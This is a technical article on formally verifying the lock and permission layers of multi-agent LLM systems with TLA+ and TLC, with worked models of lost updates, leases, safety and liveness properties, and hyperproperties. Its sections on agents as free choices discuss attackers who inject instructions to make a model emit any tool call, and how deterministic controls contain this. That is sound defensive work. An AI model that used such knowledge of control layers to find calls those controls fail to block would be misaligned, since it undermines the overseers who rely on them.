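# Formal verification of access control and concurrency control in AI agent systems

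## AI agents on shared data, and the idea of checking every state

Formal verification uses mathematical methods to establish whether a system can ever break a stated rule. Engineers have long applied it to processors, network protocols and databases. More recently, researchers have applied it to the locks and transactions that control the order of AI agents' changes to shared data, and to the permission rules that specify which changes are allowed.

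A travel booking illustrates what can go wrong there. One agent reserves a flight and another reserves a hotel, both working from a shared trip record. The flight agent reads "14 June" from the record and spends several seconds drafting its reservation. During those seconds the traveller, acting through a third agent, moves the trip to 21 June. The flight agent then submits its request, and the airline issues a ticket for 14 June. The record held the right date at every moment, the update went through, and the airline booked exactly what the agent asked for. No component failed, and the ticket is for the wrong day. (The case is an illustration that Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, constructed, and not a record of a real booking.)

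### Agents, tool calls and the two layers

Here, an agent is a language model that acts on outside systems through tool calls. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which programmers fix the sequence of actions in code. The language model in an agent directs its own process and picks its own tools, usually in a simple loop where it requests an action, receives the result, and uses it to choose the next action.

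A tool call is one such request. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside software, gives every tool a name and a list of the arguments it accepts. In the weather service example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the request consists of the tool's name and the argument "New York", and the reply contains the temperature. A request to delete a file or book a flight has the same form. The language model only writes the request. Ordinary software receives it, decides whether to carry it out, and returns a result. The protocol has no sessions, so a server cannot assume that two calls belong together. If an agent needs a database transaction that spans several calls, the server has to issue an identifier and the language model has to include it in each later call.

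The lock layer is the software that orders or blocks concurrent changes. It may use locks, which make other agents wait; leases, which are locks that expire; transactions; or version checks, which reject changes based on outdated data. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a very simple lock layer for 16 agents working on one codebase. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file into a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system git forced the second to choose another. This worked well while the project had hundreds of separate failing tests to fix. Then the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, which is one giant task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. The locks didn't prevent this because they covered only the names of tasks, not the source code.

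The permission layer allows or denies each tool call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write rules that allow a tool, deny it, or require a person's confirmation. The software checks the deny rules first, then the confirmation rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces these rules, not the language model. Instructions in a prompt influence what the model attempts, but they do not change what Claude Code allows.

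The trip-date booking breaks no permission rule, since the flight agent may book either date. The lock layer has to prevent it, and could either keep the record locked until the booking is complete or refuse the booking if the record has changed since the agent read it. Either measure has to cover the generation phase, the seconds or minutes between an agent's read and its write while the language model computes. A conventional program usually takes milliseconds to read a record and write it back.

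### Why the controls can be checked and the agent cannot

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, stresses that a language model produces its plans by statistical pattern matching, not by sound logical inference. The same request can lead to different actions each time. Nobody has a compact description of what a language model will do next, and there are far too many possible conversations to list.

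A lock is either free or held by one of a known set of agents. A permission table is a finite list of rules that a short program applies in a fixed order. An engineer can write down everything such a mechanism can do, and a computer can check all of it.

The description must still include the agent, because its calls trigger the locks and rules. Researchers usually replace the agent with a free choice among its possible actions. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for teams of agents that share locks and exchange messages. Where an agent may either approve a document or ask for revisions, the checker follows both branches, in combination with every possible ordering of the other agents' actions, even if the language model would approve almost every time.

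A result obtained this way does not depend on the agent's competence or good behaviour. If a lock works under every sequence of calls in the description, it works even when the agent making those calls is confused or controlled by an attacker. The result does not show that the agent chose well. An agent with a valid permission, up-to-date data and a properly held lock can still book a flight to the wrong city, and Xia and colleagues exclude the quality of the agents' work from what they verify.

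### States, steps and counterexamples

The description that a computer goes through is a model in the mathematical sense, not a language model. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport defines its parts in *A High-Level View of TLA+*. A state is a snapshot of the whole system, with a value for every variable, and a step is a pair of consecutive states. A condition that picks out the possible starting states and a relation that lists the possible steps together describe the system completely enough to look for wrong actions. Lamport calls this description a state machine.

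Three variables are enough to model the trip-date failure: the date in the shared record, the flight agent's copy of it, and the date on the ticket. At the start, the record holds 14 June and the other two are empty. *Read* copies the record's date to the agent. *Change* changes the record's date to 21 June. *Book* puts the agent's copy on the ticket, and is possible only after *Read*. Each step happens once. The steps leave out the language model's computation between *Read* and *Book*, but *Change* can happen in that gap. There are therefore three possible runs.

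| Order of steps | Date on the ticket | Record at the moment of booking | Record at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change, Read, Book | 21 June | 21 June | 21 June |
| Read, Change, Book | 14 June | 21 June | 21 June |
| Read, Book, Change | 14 June | 14 June | 21 June |

A state is reachable if some run arrives at it, and an invariant is a condition that must hold in every reachable state. Requiring the issued ticket to agree with the record would be too strict, because it would also rule out the run in which the traveller changed plans after the booking. That run and the faulty one end with the same values in all three variables, so checking the final state cannot distinguish them. Adding a fourth variable solves the problem. *Book* sets it to true if the agent's copy differs from the record at that moment, and the invariant is that it never becomes true. Lamport (2024) notes in *A Retrospective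 of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that extra variables can turn any requirement that nothing bad ever happens into an invariant.

A model checker is a program that explores every reachable state of a finite model and reports any that violates a stated invariant. It begins with the starting states, computes every state reachable in one step, checks the invariant on each new one, and repeats until it finds no new states. The four-variable version of the booking has nine reachable states, one of which violates the invariant. The checker prints the run that leads to that state, called a counterexample: *Read*, *Change*, *Book*. A search that moves outward from the starting states one step at a time finds a shortest counterexample, which makes it useful as a bug report.

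If the engineer responds by allowing *Book* only while the agent's copy matches the record, the violation disappears. But the search now reaches a state, after *Read* and *Change*, in which the agent can neither book nor read again, so the model needs another step that refreshes the copy. Xia and colleagues similarly observe that adding locks to a system of agents tends to change the failures rather than remove them.

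Brown University's *CS1950Y Lecture 18* uses a lock with this defect as a teaching example. Two processes share a resource. To use it, a process raises its flag, waits until the other's flag is down, and then enters. The two processes' positions can be combined in nine ways, and all are reachable except the one with both processes inside, so the lock does keep them apart. But the checker still reports a three-state counterexample, in which both processes are idle, then one raises its flag, then the other does. After that, each waits for the other forever.

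### How this differs from testing, proof and constraint solving

A test runs the real code in selected cases. A test of the booking system passes unless the date happens to change in the few seconds between reading and booking, and a tester who has not thought of that case has no reason to arrange it. In larger systems, the dangerous orderings of events are much harder to think of.

The best-known example comes from *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015). DynamoDB, a database service Amazon launched in 2012, keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Its designer had tested it extensively with simulated network faults, run it under heavy load for long periods, and written informal proofs that exposed several early bugs. A model checker then found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. Design reviews, code reviews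 and testing had all missed the bug, which took at least 35 steps to reproduce. The account comes from engineers who were promoting the method inside the company, but ordinary tests seem unlikely to have found that sequence.

One clear advantage of testing is that it runs the actual program. A model checker examines a description, and Lamport says plainly that a correct description does not prevent coding errors.

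Exhaustive search also needs a finite and fairly small model. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, calls the growth in the number of states the major problem of the field. A system of *n* processes with *m* states each can have *m*<sup>*n*</sup> states, so ten copies of a three-state process could have 59,049. Engineers therefore set bounds, such as two agents and one record. *Token Coherence* (2026) checks a scheme for three agents sharing one document, which has about 2,400 states. The paper suggests that the scheme also works for ten agents but rightly does not claim this, because that case was not checked. Larger bounds are sometimes practical. Xia and colleagues checked systems of up to seven agents, one of them with 7.7 million states, in under a minute each.

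A mathematical proof can cover any number of agents at once, without anyone having to list the states. The standard technique is to look for an inductive invariant, which is a condition that is true at the start and that no step can make false, even a step from a state the system never reaches. Finding the invariant is the hard part. Clarke and colleagues recall that the proofs of the 1960s and 1970s were tedious, demanded ingenuity, and did not scale to large programs, which made automatic search attractive. AI agents have begun to do some of this work. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), agents propose an invariant, use a model checker to look for a counterexample, strengthen the invariant accordingly, and then write a proof that a separate program checks.

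Constraint solving suits questions about a set of rules at a single moment. For example, an engineer might ask whether any request can delete a payroll file without matching a deny rule. A solver treats the rules as logical formulas and searches for a request that satisfies them. It doesn't have to go through every possible request, so it can handle an unlimited number of file names. But this kind of check leaves out the sequence of events. If an administrator withdraws a permission after the permission check and before the deletion, the deletion still goes ahead, even if the rules are correct at both moments. Finding this kind of fault requires a model with states and an order of events.

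### TLA+, TLC and related tools

Most of the work on agent systems discussed here uses TLA+, a language that Lamport created for describing systems as states and steps, and TLC, its standard model checker. A TLA+ description typically has the form `Init ∧ □[Next]_vars`. *Init* is the condition on starting states and *Next* is the relation that lists the possible steps. The box means "always", so the formula asserts that the system starts in a permitted state and that every step either satisfies *Next* or leaves the variables as they were. The booking step from the trip-date example looks like this:

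```
Book == /\ copy # none
        /\ booked = none
        /\ booked' = copy
        /\ stale' = (copy # record)
        /\ UNCHANGED <<record, copy>>
```

`/\` means "and", `#` means "is not equal to", and a name with a prime stands for the value after the step. The first two lines give the conditions for the step to be possible, and the rest describe what it does. Programmers who find this notation intimidating can write in PlusCal, which looks more like a programming language. A tool translates PlusCal into TLA+.

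SPIN is an older model checker. *Agentproof* (2026) points out that developers have to translate an agent workflow into SPIN's own input language by hand. Alloy describes states as sets and relations. Newcombe and colleagues tried it before TLA+ and found no practical way to represent the nested data structures they needed. Apalache reads TLA+ but uses a constraint solver instead of listing states one at a time.

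### From concurrent programs to AI agents

Lamport began writing algorithms for several simultaneous processes in 1973 and soon found that they were easy to get wrong. Robert Floyd had shown in 1967 how to prove properties of a program that runs alone, and Lamport credits a 1975 paper by Ed Ashcroft with the idea of invariance. Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) combined Floyd's approach with invariance into a method for concurrent programs. It also introduced the division of requirements into safety and liveness, which the next section explains.

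Model checking followed in 1981, when Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France independently published the founding papers. Emerson recalled that their colleagues responded mostly with confusion and disinterest. The three received the Turing Award for 2007, by which time hardware makers depended on the technique. Lamport developed TLA+ in the early 1990s, and engineers at DEC and Compaq used it to check how the processors in one computer keep their copies of shared memory consistent, a problem similar to that of agents with copies of a shared record. Amazon's engineers began using formal specification in 2011. In a 2015 article, Newcombe and colleagues reported that Amazon had applied TLA+ to ten large systems and that newcomers got useful results within two to three weeks.

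Language models were first used in this field to write specifications. The TLA+ Foundation, which now looks after the TLA+ language, ran a challenge on generative AI in 2025, according to *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026). *SysMoBench* (2025) measured how well AI could write TLA+ models of existing system code, starting with a simple lock from an operating system. *Specula* (2026) generated such models from code and checked them automatically.

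In 2026, researchers also began checking agent systems themselves. *AgentRFC* (2026) checked the protocols agents use to communicate against 11 invariants and replayed the counterexamples on live software. Khan used TLC to show failures of the trip-date kind. Xia and colleagues combined the two lines of work. An AI agent wrote rules for how a team of other agents would share locks and messages, TLC searched the rules for faults, and the agent used the counterexamples to repair them. Of 48 sets of rules, 30 passed on the first attempt. TLC found faults in the other 18, which all passed after at most four repairs.

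## Writing the model and the properties to check

Whether a person or an AI agent writes the model, someone has to decide which variables to keep, where one step ends and the next begins, which outside events to include, and how much to assume about the agents. The checker searches only the behavior that the model includes. For example, if a model treats an agent's read and write as a single step, the checker will miss data loss that occurs when another agent writes between the two.

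### Choosing the variables

A variable belongs in the model if some step depends on it or some property refers to it. For a lock layer, these variables are usually the shared records, the holder of each lock, what each agent has read, and what each agent will do next. The model can leave out prompts, conversations and the language model's reasoning.

Khan's model of agents with a shared memory consists of the memory cells, the list of available tools, and a log of operations. Each log entry records the values and tools that the agent saw when it read, and those in place when it wrote. The length of the log serves as a clock, so the model can express "before" and "after" without real time. The model includes the list of tools because a tool can disappear while an agent is planning to use it, a failure that database theory does not cover. An engineer whose tools never change could leave out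 the list.

A model can also use a smaller range of values than the real system. The trip-date model needed only two dates, because the fault depends only on whether the date changed. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, reduces a language model's possible outputs to a short list of symbols: one for each capability the agent has declared (such as reading files) and one for anything else. With ten declared capabilities and sequences of eight calls, there are 11<sup>8</sup>, or about 214 million, possible sequences, which is few enough for a computer to go through them all.

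### Choosing the steps

A step is atomic if no other process can act partway through it. *Pretending Atomicity* (Lamport and Schneider, 1989) begins with two processes that each add one to a shared number *x*. If each addition is atomic, *x* always rises by 2. If reading *x* and storing the result are separate steps, *x* rises by 1 or 2, because both processes may read the same value.

An agent generates its output between reading from memory and writing to it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) includes a log of four agents sharing a memory. Agent 1 saved the value 52 under the name "eighth_term" at 21:24:15. Five seconds later, agent 3 saved 77 under the same name, and both agents received the reply "saved". In its next step, 38 seconds after its first, agent 1 read the entry and got 77. In *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared key at the same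 time, and all 20 trials produced silent overwrites.

The model therefore has to let other processes take steps during the generation phase, although generation doesn't need a step of its own. According to Lamport and Schneider, an engineer can merge consecutive operations of one process if at most one of them touches a shared variable. The language model's computation touches no shared variables, so it can be merged with either the read before it or the write after it. Merging all three would prevent other processes from taking steps between the read and the write.

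This rule covers only safety properties that do not depend on the states between the merged steps. In Lamport and Schneider's example, a program starts with *x* equal to *y*, sets *y* to *x* + 1, and then sets *x* to *y*. Merging the two assignments hides the state in which *x* and *y* differ, even though no other process is involved.

Khan assumes that an agent writes all its planned changes to memory in one step. This is correct for a tool that makes the changes in a single database transaction, but a tool that updates two files one after the other needs two steps in the model, because another agent may read both files between the updates.

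### Two agents and one counter

The following TLA+ model describes two agents, A and B, that share a counter `x` without a lock. Each agent reads the counter once and then writes back the value it read plus one.

```
---- MODULE Counter ----
EXTENDS Naturals
VARIABLES x, pc, copy
vars   == <<x, pc, copy>>
Agents == {"A", "B"}

Init == /\ x    = 0
        /\ pc   = [a \in Agents |-> "read"]
        /\ copy = [a \in Agents |-> 0]

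Read(a)  == /\ pc[a] = "read"
            /\ copy' = [copy EXCEPT ![a] = x]
            /\ pc'   = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "write"]
            /\ UNCHANGED x

Write(a) == /\ pc[a] = "write"
            /\ x'    = copy[a] + 1
            /\ pc'   = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "done"]
            /\ UNCHANGED copy

AllDone  == \A a \in Agents : pc[a] = "done"
Finished == AllDone /\ UNCHANGED vars

Next  == (\E a \in Agents : Read(a) \/ Write(a)) \/ Finished
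Spec  == Init /\ [][Next]_vars
Total == AllDone => x = 2
====
```

`\A` means "for every", `\E` means "for some", `\/` means "or", and `=>` means "implies". `pc` and `copy` are tables with one entry per agent, and `EXCEPT` changes a single entry. `pc`, short for "program counter", holds each agent's next action, so an agent whose entry is "write" is in its generation phase. `Total` is the invariant to check: once both agents have finished, `x` is 2.

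`Finished` lets the model stay in its final state after both writes. Without it, no further step would be possible, and TLC would report a deadlock. The course notes *Specifying Systems in TLA+* mention switching off TLC's deadlock check as an alternative for programs that are supposed to stop.

The model has 13 reachable states. In this list, "holds 0" means that the agent has read 0 and not yet written.

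| State | x | Agent A | Agent B | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ready | ready | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 0 | holds 0 | ready | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 0 | ready | holds 0 | 5, 6 |
| 4 | 1 | done, had read 0 | ready | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | holds 0 | holds 0 | 8, 9 |
| 6 | 1 | ready | done, had read 0 | 10 |
| 7 | 1 | done, had read 0 | holds 1 | 11 |
| 8 | 1 | done, had read 0 | holds 0 | 12 |
| 9 | 1 | holds 0 | done, had read 0 | 12 |
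| 10 | 1 | holds 1 | done, had read 0 | 13 |
| 11 | 2 | done, had read 0 | done, had read 1 | end |
| 12 | 1 | done, had read 0 | done, had read 0 | end |
| 13 | 2 | done, had read 1 | done, had read 0 | end |

`pc` has to be a variable because in states 1, 2, 3 and 5 the counter and both copies are 0, and only `pc` distinguishes an agent that has read 0 from one that has read nothing. The number of states also depends on small choices in the model. If each agent erased its copy after writing, states 11 and 13 would be the same and the model would have 12 states.

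Each agent must read before it writes, which leaves six possible schedules.

| Order of steps | States visited | Final x |
|---|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 | 2 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 1, 3, 6, 10, 13 | 2 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 1, 2, 5, 8, 12 | 1 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 1, 2, 5, 9, 12 | 1 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 1, 3, 5, 8, 12 | 1 |
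| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 1, 3, 5, 9, 12 | 1 |

Four of the six schedules lose an update, and all four end in state 12, the only state that violates `Total`. A checker needs to print only one of these schedules as a counterexample. The counterexample has four steps, the fewest possible, because both agents must finish before the invariant can fail.

```
Start               x = 0   A ready     B ready
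A reads 0           x = 0   A holds 0   B ready
B reads 0           x = 0   A holds 0   B holds 0
A writes 0 + 1      x = 1   A done      B holds 0
B writes 0 + 1      x = 1   A done      B done
```

These numbers depend on how the model is divided into steps. If each agent reads and writes in a single step, the model needs no copies and has four states and two schedules. Both schedules end with `x` at 2, so the checker reports no error. If the generation phase gets its own step, there are 22 states and 20 schedules, 18 of which lose an update. The final states are the same three as before, so the extra step adds no new outcomes. The share of schedules that lose an update rises from four in six to 18 in 20, but this share is not a failure rate, because how often real agents lose an update depends on their timing, which the model leaves out.

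### Crashes, retries, expiry and administrators

The model needs a step for every outside event that the design is supposed to survive. *AgentRFC* distinguishes steps that the protocol prescribes, steps that happen without malice (such as a credential expiring), and steps that an attacker takes. A reader of a counterexample can then see whether the failure requires an attacker.

A crash stops an agent and erases its own memory, but leaves everything stored elsewhere. In the counter model, a crash between reading and writing does not corrupt `x`. If the agent held a lock, the same crash would leave the lock held by an agent that will never release it. The engineer has to decide for each variable whether its value survives a crash.

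When a reply goes missing, the sender can't know whether the write took effect, so it retries the request. *CoAgent* (2026) distinguishes blind writes, which set a value regardless of what was there, from writes that build on the existing value, such as adding an entry to a list. According to *CoAgent*, repeating a blind write is harmless, but repeating a request to create an entry produces two entries.

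Repeating a write is harmless only if nobody else writes in the meantime. In the counter example, suppose A reads 0 and sends "set x to 1", B reads 1 and writes 2, and then A's software, having missed the first reply, sends "set x to 1" again. The counter returns to 1 and B's change is lost, although this schedule was safe without retries. If the tool offered "add one to x" instead, the repeated request would leave the counter at 3 instead of 2. The model should therefore allow a retry at any time after the original write.

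The simplest way to model a lease is to let it expire at any moment after an agent receives it. This covers agents of any speed and leases of any length without a clock. It can also produce false alarms when a design relies on actual durations, and the model then needs a variable for time. An administrator can be modeled as another process that adds or removes permissions at any moment, including between a permission check and the action that follows. Each of these events adds many states, so engineers often limit a run to a small number of them, such as one crash and one retry.

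### The agent as a free choice

The agents in the counter model are well behaved. A real agent might write 7, write without reading, or never write at all. The free choice described earlier covers such behaviour by letting the agent propose any call at any time:

```
AnyCall(a) == /\ request[a] = none
              /\ \E c \in Calls :
                   request' = [request EXCEPT ![a] = c]
              /\ UNCHANGED <<x, lock, perm>>
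```

`Calls` is the set of all combinations of tool and arguments in the model. The step only files a request and leaves the counter, the lock and the permissions unchanged, because separate steps for the lock and permission layers determine what happens next.

*CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for chaining several security controls around an agent, also assumes that an attacker can make the language model emit any operation, with any arguments and destination, and repeat it. The design treats each emitted operation as only data until a deterministic program admits it and issues a single-use permit to carry it out.

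Results under this assumption hold for any language model. Let *M* be the set of runs that the model allows with free agents, and *R* the set of runs that can occur with a particular language model in their place. Every call the real agent makes is one that a free agent could make, so *R* is a subset of *M*. If every run in *M* satisfies a property, so does every run in *R*. A new prompt or version of the language model can change which runs occur and how often, but cannot produce a run outside *M*.

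*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) uses the example of a $100,000 budget from which agent A may spend $45,000 and agent B may spend $60,000. Either purchase is fine alone, but if each agent checks only its own accounts, together they can spend $105,000. In Sterling's design, agents send proposals to a central program that sees the whole budget and rejects any proposal that would break a stated invariant. Sterling proves that the invariants hold for any proposal, including one caused by hallucination or prompt injection. The proof doesn't help if someone states the budget rule incorrectly, because the program will then enforce the incorrect rule.

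The argument depends on *R* being a subset of *M*. Metere's only assumption about the language model's surroundings is that the software can intercept every tool call before it takes effect. If an agent can also open a command line and edit the database directly, some of its runs are outside *M*. "Any call" also has limits. *CONTINUITY* assumes that an attacker cannot forge a digital signature without the key, and in a model where agents could guess keys, every design that relies on signatures would be unsafe.

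Free agents also change which properties make sense. `Total` fails at once if an agent may write 7, and no lock could prevent that. A suitable property, concerning only the lock layer, would be that no write replaces a value that has changed since the agent read it. Khan instead assumes that what an agent reads fully determines what it writes. In Khan's definition, working from old data counts as a fault only if the old value differs from the newly written one. Khan acknowledges that real language models are random and that the definition can miss cases in which an agent relied on unstable data.

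The blog post *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* objects that free agents can produce counterexamples that no real language model would follow, and that in practice it is hard to tell a design flaw from an artefact of the formal model.

Whether an unrealistic counterexample reveals a real flaw depends on which part of it is unrealistic. If it is the agent's choice of calls, the flaw is real, because the controls accepted them all. An attacker who can inject instructions will look for sequences that a cooperative agent would never try. If the unrealistic part is something the surrounding software cannot do, such as delivering a message that nobody sent, the model is wrong and the engineer has to correct it. *AgentRFC* has a separate label, MODEL-FAIL, for findings that result from an unsupported assumption in the model.

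The objection is stronger when there is no attacker and the fix takes a lot of work, because a counterexample doesn't show how likely the failure is. In that case the engineer may want to restrict the agent's choices in the model, but this is sound only if ordinary software enforces the restriction. For example, the engineer can assume that agents read before they write if the tool rejects writes from agents that haven't read, but an instruction in the prompt doesn't justify that assumption.

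### Safety and liveness

Lamport divided requirements into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, in which the last state repeats forever if the system stops. A property is a set of runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set.

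A property *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀β : σ<sub>*i*</sub>β ∉ *P*

Here σ is a run, σ<sub>*i*</sub> is its first *i* states, and β is any infinite continuation. `Total` is a safety property because once the counter model reaches state 12, an update is lost, and no continuation can remove that state from the run.

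*P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation that belongs to *P*:

∀α ∃β : αβ ∈ *P*

"Both agents eventually finish" is a liveness property. No finite run can violate it, because the agents could still finish later. A counterexample must be an infinite run, which a checker prints as a sequence of states that ends in a loop or stays in its last state forever.

"Both agents eventually finish, and `x` is then 2" is neither a safety property nor a liveness property, but it combines one of each. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way. If *S* is the smallest safety property that contains *P*, and *L* consists of the runs in *P* and all runs outside *S*, then the runs in both *S* and *L* are exactly those in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite beginning of a run has a continuation in *L*. If one had none, all its continuations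 would be in *S* but outside *P*. Removing them from *S* would leave a smaller safety property that still contained *P*, which contradicts the choice of *S*.

Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property, even though it sounds like progress, because a deadlock happens at an identifiable point and cannot be undone. Freedom from starvation, which means that each process keeps making progress, is a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "the agent gets the lock within 60 ticks" is violated if the agent still doesn't have the lock at tick 61.

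Liveness properties require an extra assumption because the formula `[][Next]_vars` restricts which steps may happen but doesn't require any to happen, so both agents could stand still forever. Lamport observed in 1977 that liveness proofs must exclude schedules that always favour one process, but that these schedules make no difference to safety. TLA+ users exclude them with fairness conditions. Under weak fairness, a step that stays possible must eventually happen. Under strong fairness, a step must eventually happen if it keeps becoming possible, even if it is sometimes impossible in between.

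With AI agents, the engineer has to be careful about where to assume fairness. Fairness for `Write("A")` would mean that the language model always eventually makes its call, which nothing guarantees. Fairness for lease expiry is much easier to justify because it concerns ordinary software. A check can therefore show that every lease eventually ends whatever the agents do, but it can't show that every task gets finished unless the engineer assumes something about the language model.

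### Properties that refer to the past

The fourth variable in the trip-date model, which recorded whether the agent had booked from an outdated copy, is a history variable: it stores a fact about earlier states so that an invariant can refer to it. For the counter, the engineer can add `ver`, which counts writes, `seen`, which holds the count at the time of each agent's reading, and `lost`, which starts as false:

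```
in Read(a):    seen' = [seen EXCEPT ![a] = ver]
in Write(a):   ver'  = ver + 1
               lost' = (lost \/ seen[a] # ver)
```

The invariant `~lost` ("not lost") fails only in state 12. Unlike `Total`, it still applies if the agents may write any number. Comparing `x` with the agent's copy would be less reliable, because if one agent adds one and another subtracts one, the counter returns to its old value and a third agent's outdated copy would look current.

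A history variable must not affect the modelled system, so no step may use it as a condition or to compute an ordinary variable. Deleting it should leave the runs otherwise unchanged. If `Write(a)` were possible only when `seen[a]` equalled `ver`, the model would describe a system with version checks, and a result with no violations would not apply to code without them. In Lamport's view, what a program does next depends only on its current state. A control that has to act on a past event must therefore store that event in an ordinary variable.

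History variables can add states to a model. The three above leave the counter model with 13 states because their values follow from the other variables, but a variable recording the most recent writer would split state 12 in two. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) also discusses using such variables to show that an implementation is correct with respect to a more abstract description.

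### A table of properties

The properties below cover the main duties of the lock layer and the permission layer. In the formulas, `lock` is the agent that holds the lock, `perm` is the set of agents that may write, and `crashed` marks agents that have crashed. An agent is "inside" while it does something that only one agent may do at a time. The history variable `uses` counts how often each approval has led to an action.

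| Property | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | `\A a, b \in Agents : (pc[a] = "inside" /\ pc[b] = "inside") => a = b` | safety |
| No deadlock | `AllDone \/ ENABLED SystemStep` | safety |
| No abandoned lock | `\A a \in Agents : (lock = a /\ crashed[a]) ~> (lock # a)` | liveness |
| No lost update | `~lost` | safety, with history variables |
| No write without permission at the moment it takes effect | `[][\A a \in Agents : Write(a) => a \in perm]_vars` | safety, about steps |
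| No approval used twice | `\A p \in Approvals : uses[p] <= 1` | safety, with a history variable |

`ENABLED` means that a step is possible. `SystemStep` stands for any step by an agent or the lock layer, and `AllDone` here counts crashed agents as finished. TLC's built-in deadlock check reports only states in which no step is possible. If an administrator can change permissions at any time, some step is always possible, so the check reports nothing even when both agents are stuck. The formula in the table avoids this by leaving out the administrator's steps.

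The symbol `~>` ("leads to") means that whenever the left side is true, the right side is true then or later. An invariant that no crashed agent ever holds a lock would be too strict for a system with leases, where a crashed agent's lock remains taken until the lease runs out.

The permission property requires that the permissions in the state just before each write allow it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines access control the same way, requiring each operation to match its requester's rights in the preceding state. A formula that used the permissions at the time of the agent's request would allow a write even if an administrator had withdrawn the permission after the request.

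TLC normally stops at the first violation, so *AgentRFC* checks each invariant in a separate run and obtains a counterexample for each one that fails. An implication such as `Total` holds trivially in a model where the agents never finish. To rule this out, the engineer can use TLC to check `~AllDone` and confirm that it finds a violation.

### Properties that compare several runs

Some security requirements cannot appear in a table like this one. For example, agent A might handle a secret that is either 0 or 1, while agent B can see whether a shared lock is free or busy. B must not learn the secret, so what B sees must not depend on it. The following three systems each have two possible runs.

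| System | B's view if the secret is 0 | B's view if the secret is 1 | Leaks the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | free | free | no |
| Second | busy | busy | no |
| Third | free | busy | yes |

No property of single runs, such as an invariant, can express the requirement. Suppose a set of runs *P* did, so that a system is acceptable exactly when all its runs are in *P*. The first two systems are acceptable, so *P* must contain all four of their runs. Both runs of the third system are among those four, so it would wrongly count as acceptable. A permission layer can satisfy every formula in the previous table and still reveal the secret.

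Clarkson and Schneider call requirements of this kind hyperproperties. A property is a set of runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets, each consisting of all the possible runs of an acceptable system. Their main example is noninterference, which requires that removing the commands of users with high security clearance does not change what users with low clearance observe.

Engineers can still check many hyperproperties with ordinary tools by running two copies of the system in one model. The copies get different secrets but the same inputs and choices for B, and the invariant is that B's view is the same in both. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) shows how to do this in TLA+. The method also covers requirements that another run exist, such as one that combines the secret inputs of one run with the public events of another. *Logics and Algorithms for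 Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys specialised languages for hyperproperties.

Lamport and Schneider's method does not extend to properties that involve probabilities. One such property is differential privacy, which limits how much the probability of any output may change when one person's data changes. Yavuz (2026) addresses it in *Verifying Differential Privacy in TLA+ via Self-Products*.

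The argument for modelling agents as free choices does not hold for all hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that freely chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that possible outputs do not depend on secrets. A version that always outputs the secret bit has fewer runs and violates the policy. Similarly, a free agent might write anything into a shared record, so B's possible views are the same for every secret. The model therefore satisfies the policy, even though one of the agents it allows is a real agent that copies the secret into the record.

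The requirement that two copies always give B equal views carries over from the free model to a real agent, because any two runs that violate it with a real agent are also runs of the free model. But it is very strict, because if A can choose freely in each copy, B's views are equal only when nothing A does can affect them. Agents that share a counter or a lock violate this requirement by design, so it suits only agents that are supposed to be isolated from each other.

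## Checking locks and leases

A lock prevents the lost update in the counter example if each agent takes it before reading and keeps it until after writing. The model needs one more variable, `lock`, which starts as `none`, and two more steps:

```
Acquire(a) == /\ pc[a] = "acquire"
              /\ lock  = none
              /\ lock' = a
              /\ pc'   = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "read"]
              /\ UNCHANGED <<x, copy>>

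Release(a) == /\ pc[a] = "release"
              /\ lock' = none
              /\ pc'   = [pc EXCEPT ![a] = "done"]
              /\ UNCHANGED <<x, copy>>
```

Each agent now starts at "acquire" instead of "read", and `Write` leads to "release" instead of "done". While A holds the lock, B cannot take a step, so only two schedules remain, one in which A finishes before B starts and one in which B goes first. Both end with `x` at 2. The model has 17 reachable states, and `Total` holds in all of them.

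If the agents take the lock only for the write, both can read 0 beforehand, and `Total` fails as it did without a lock. The lock therefore has to cover the generation phase, and any other agent that needs the record waits while the language model computes. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had this problem when its coding agents claimed tasks through a shared file protected by a lock. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

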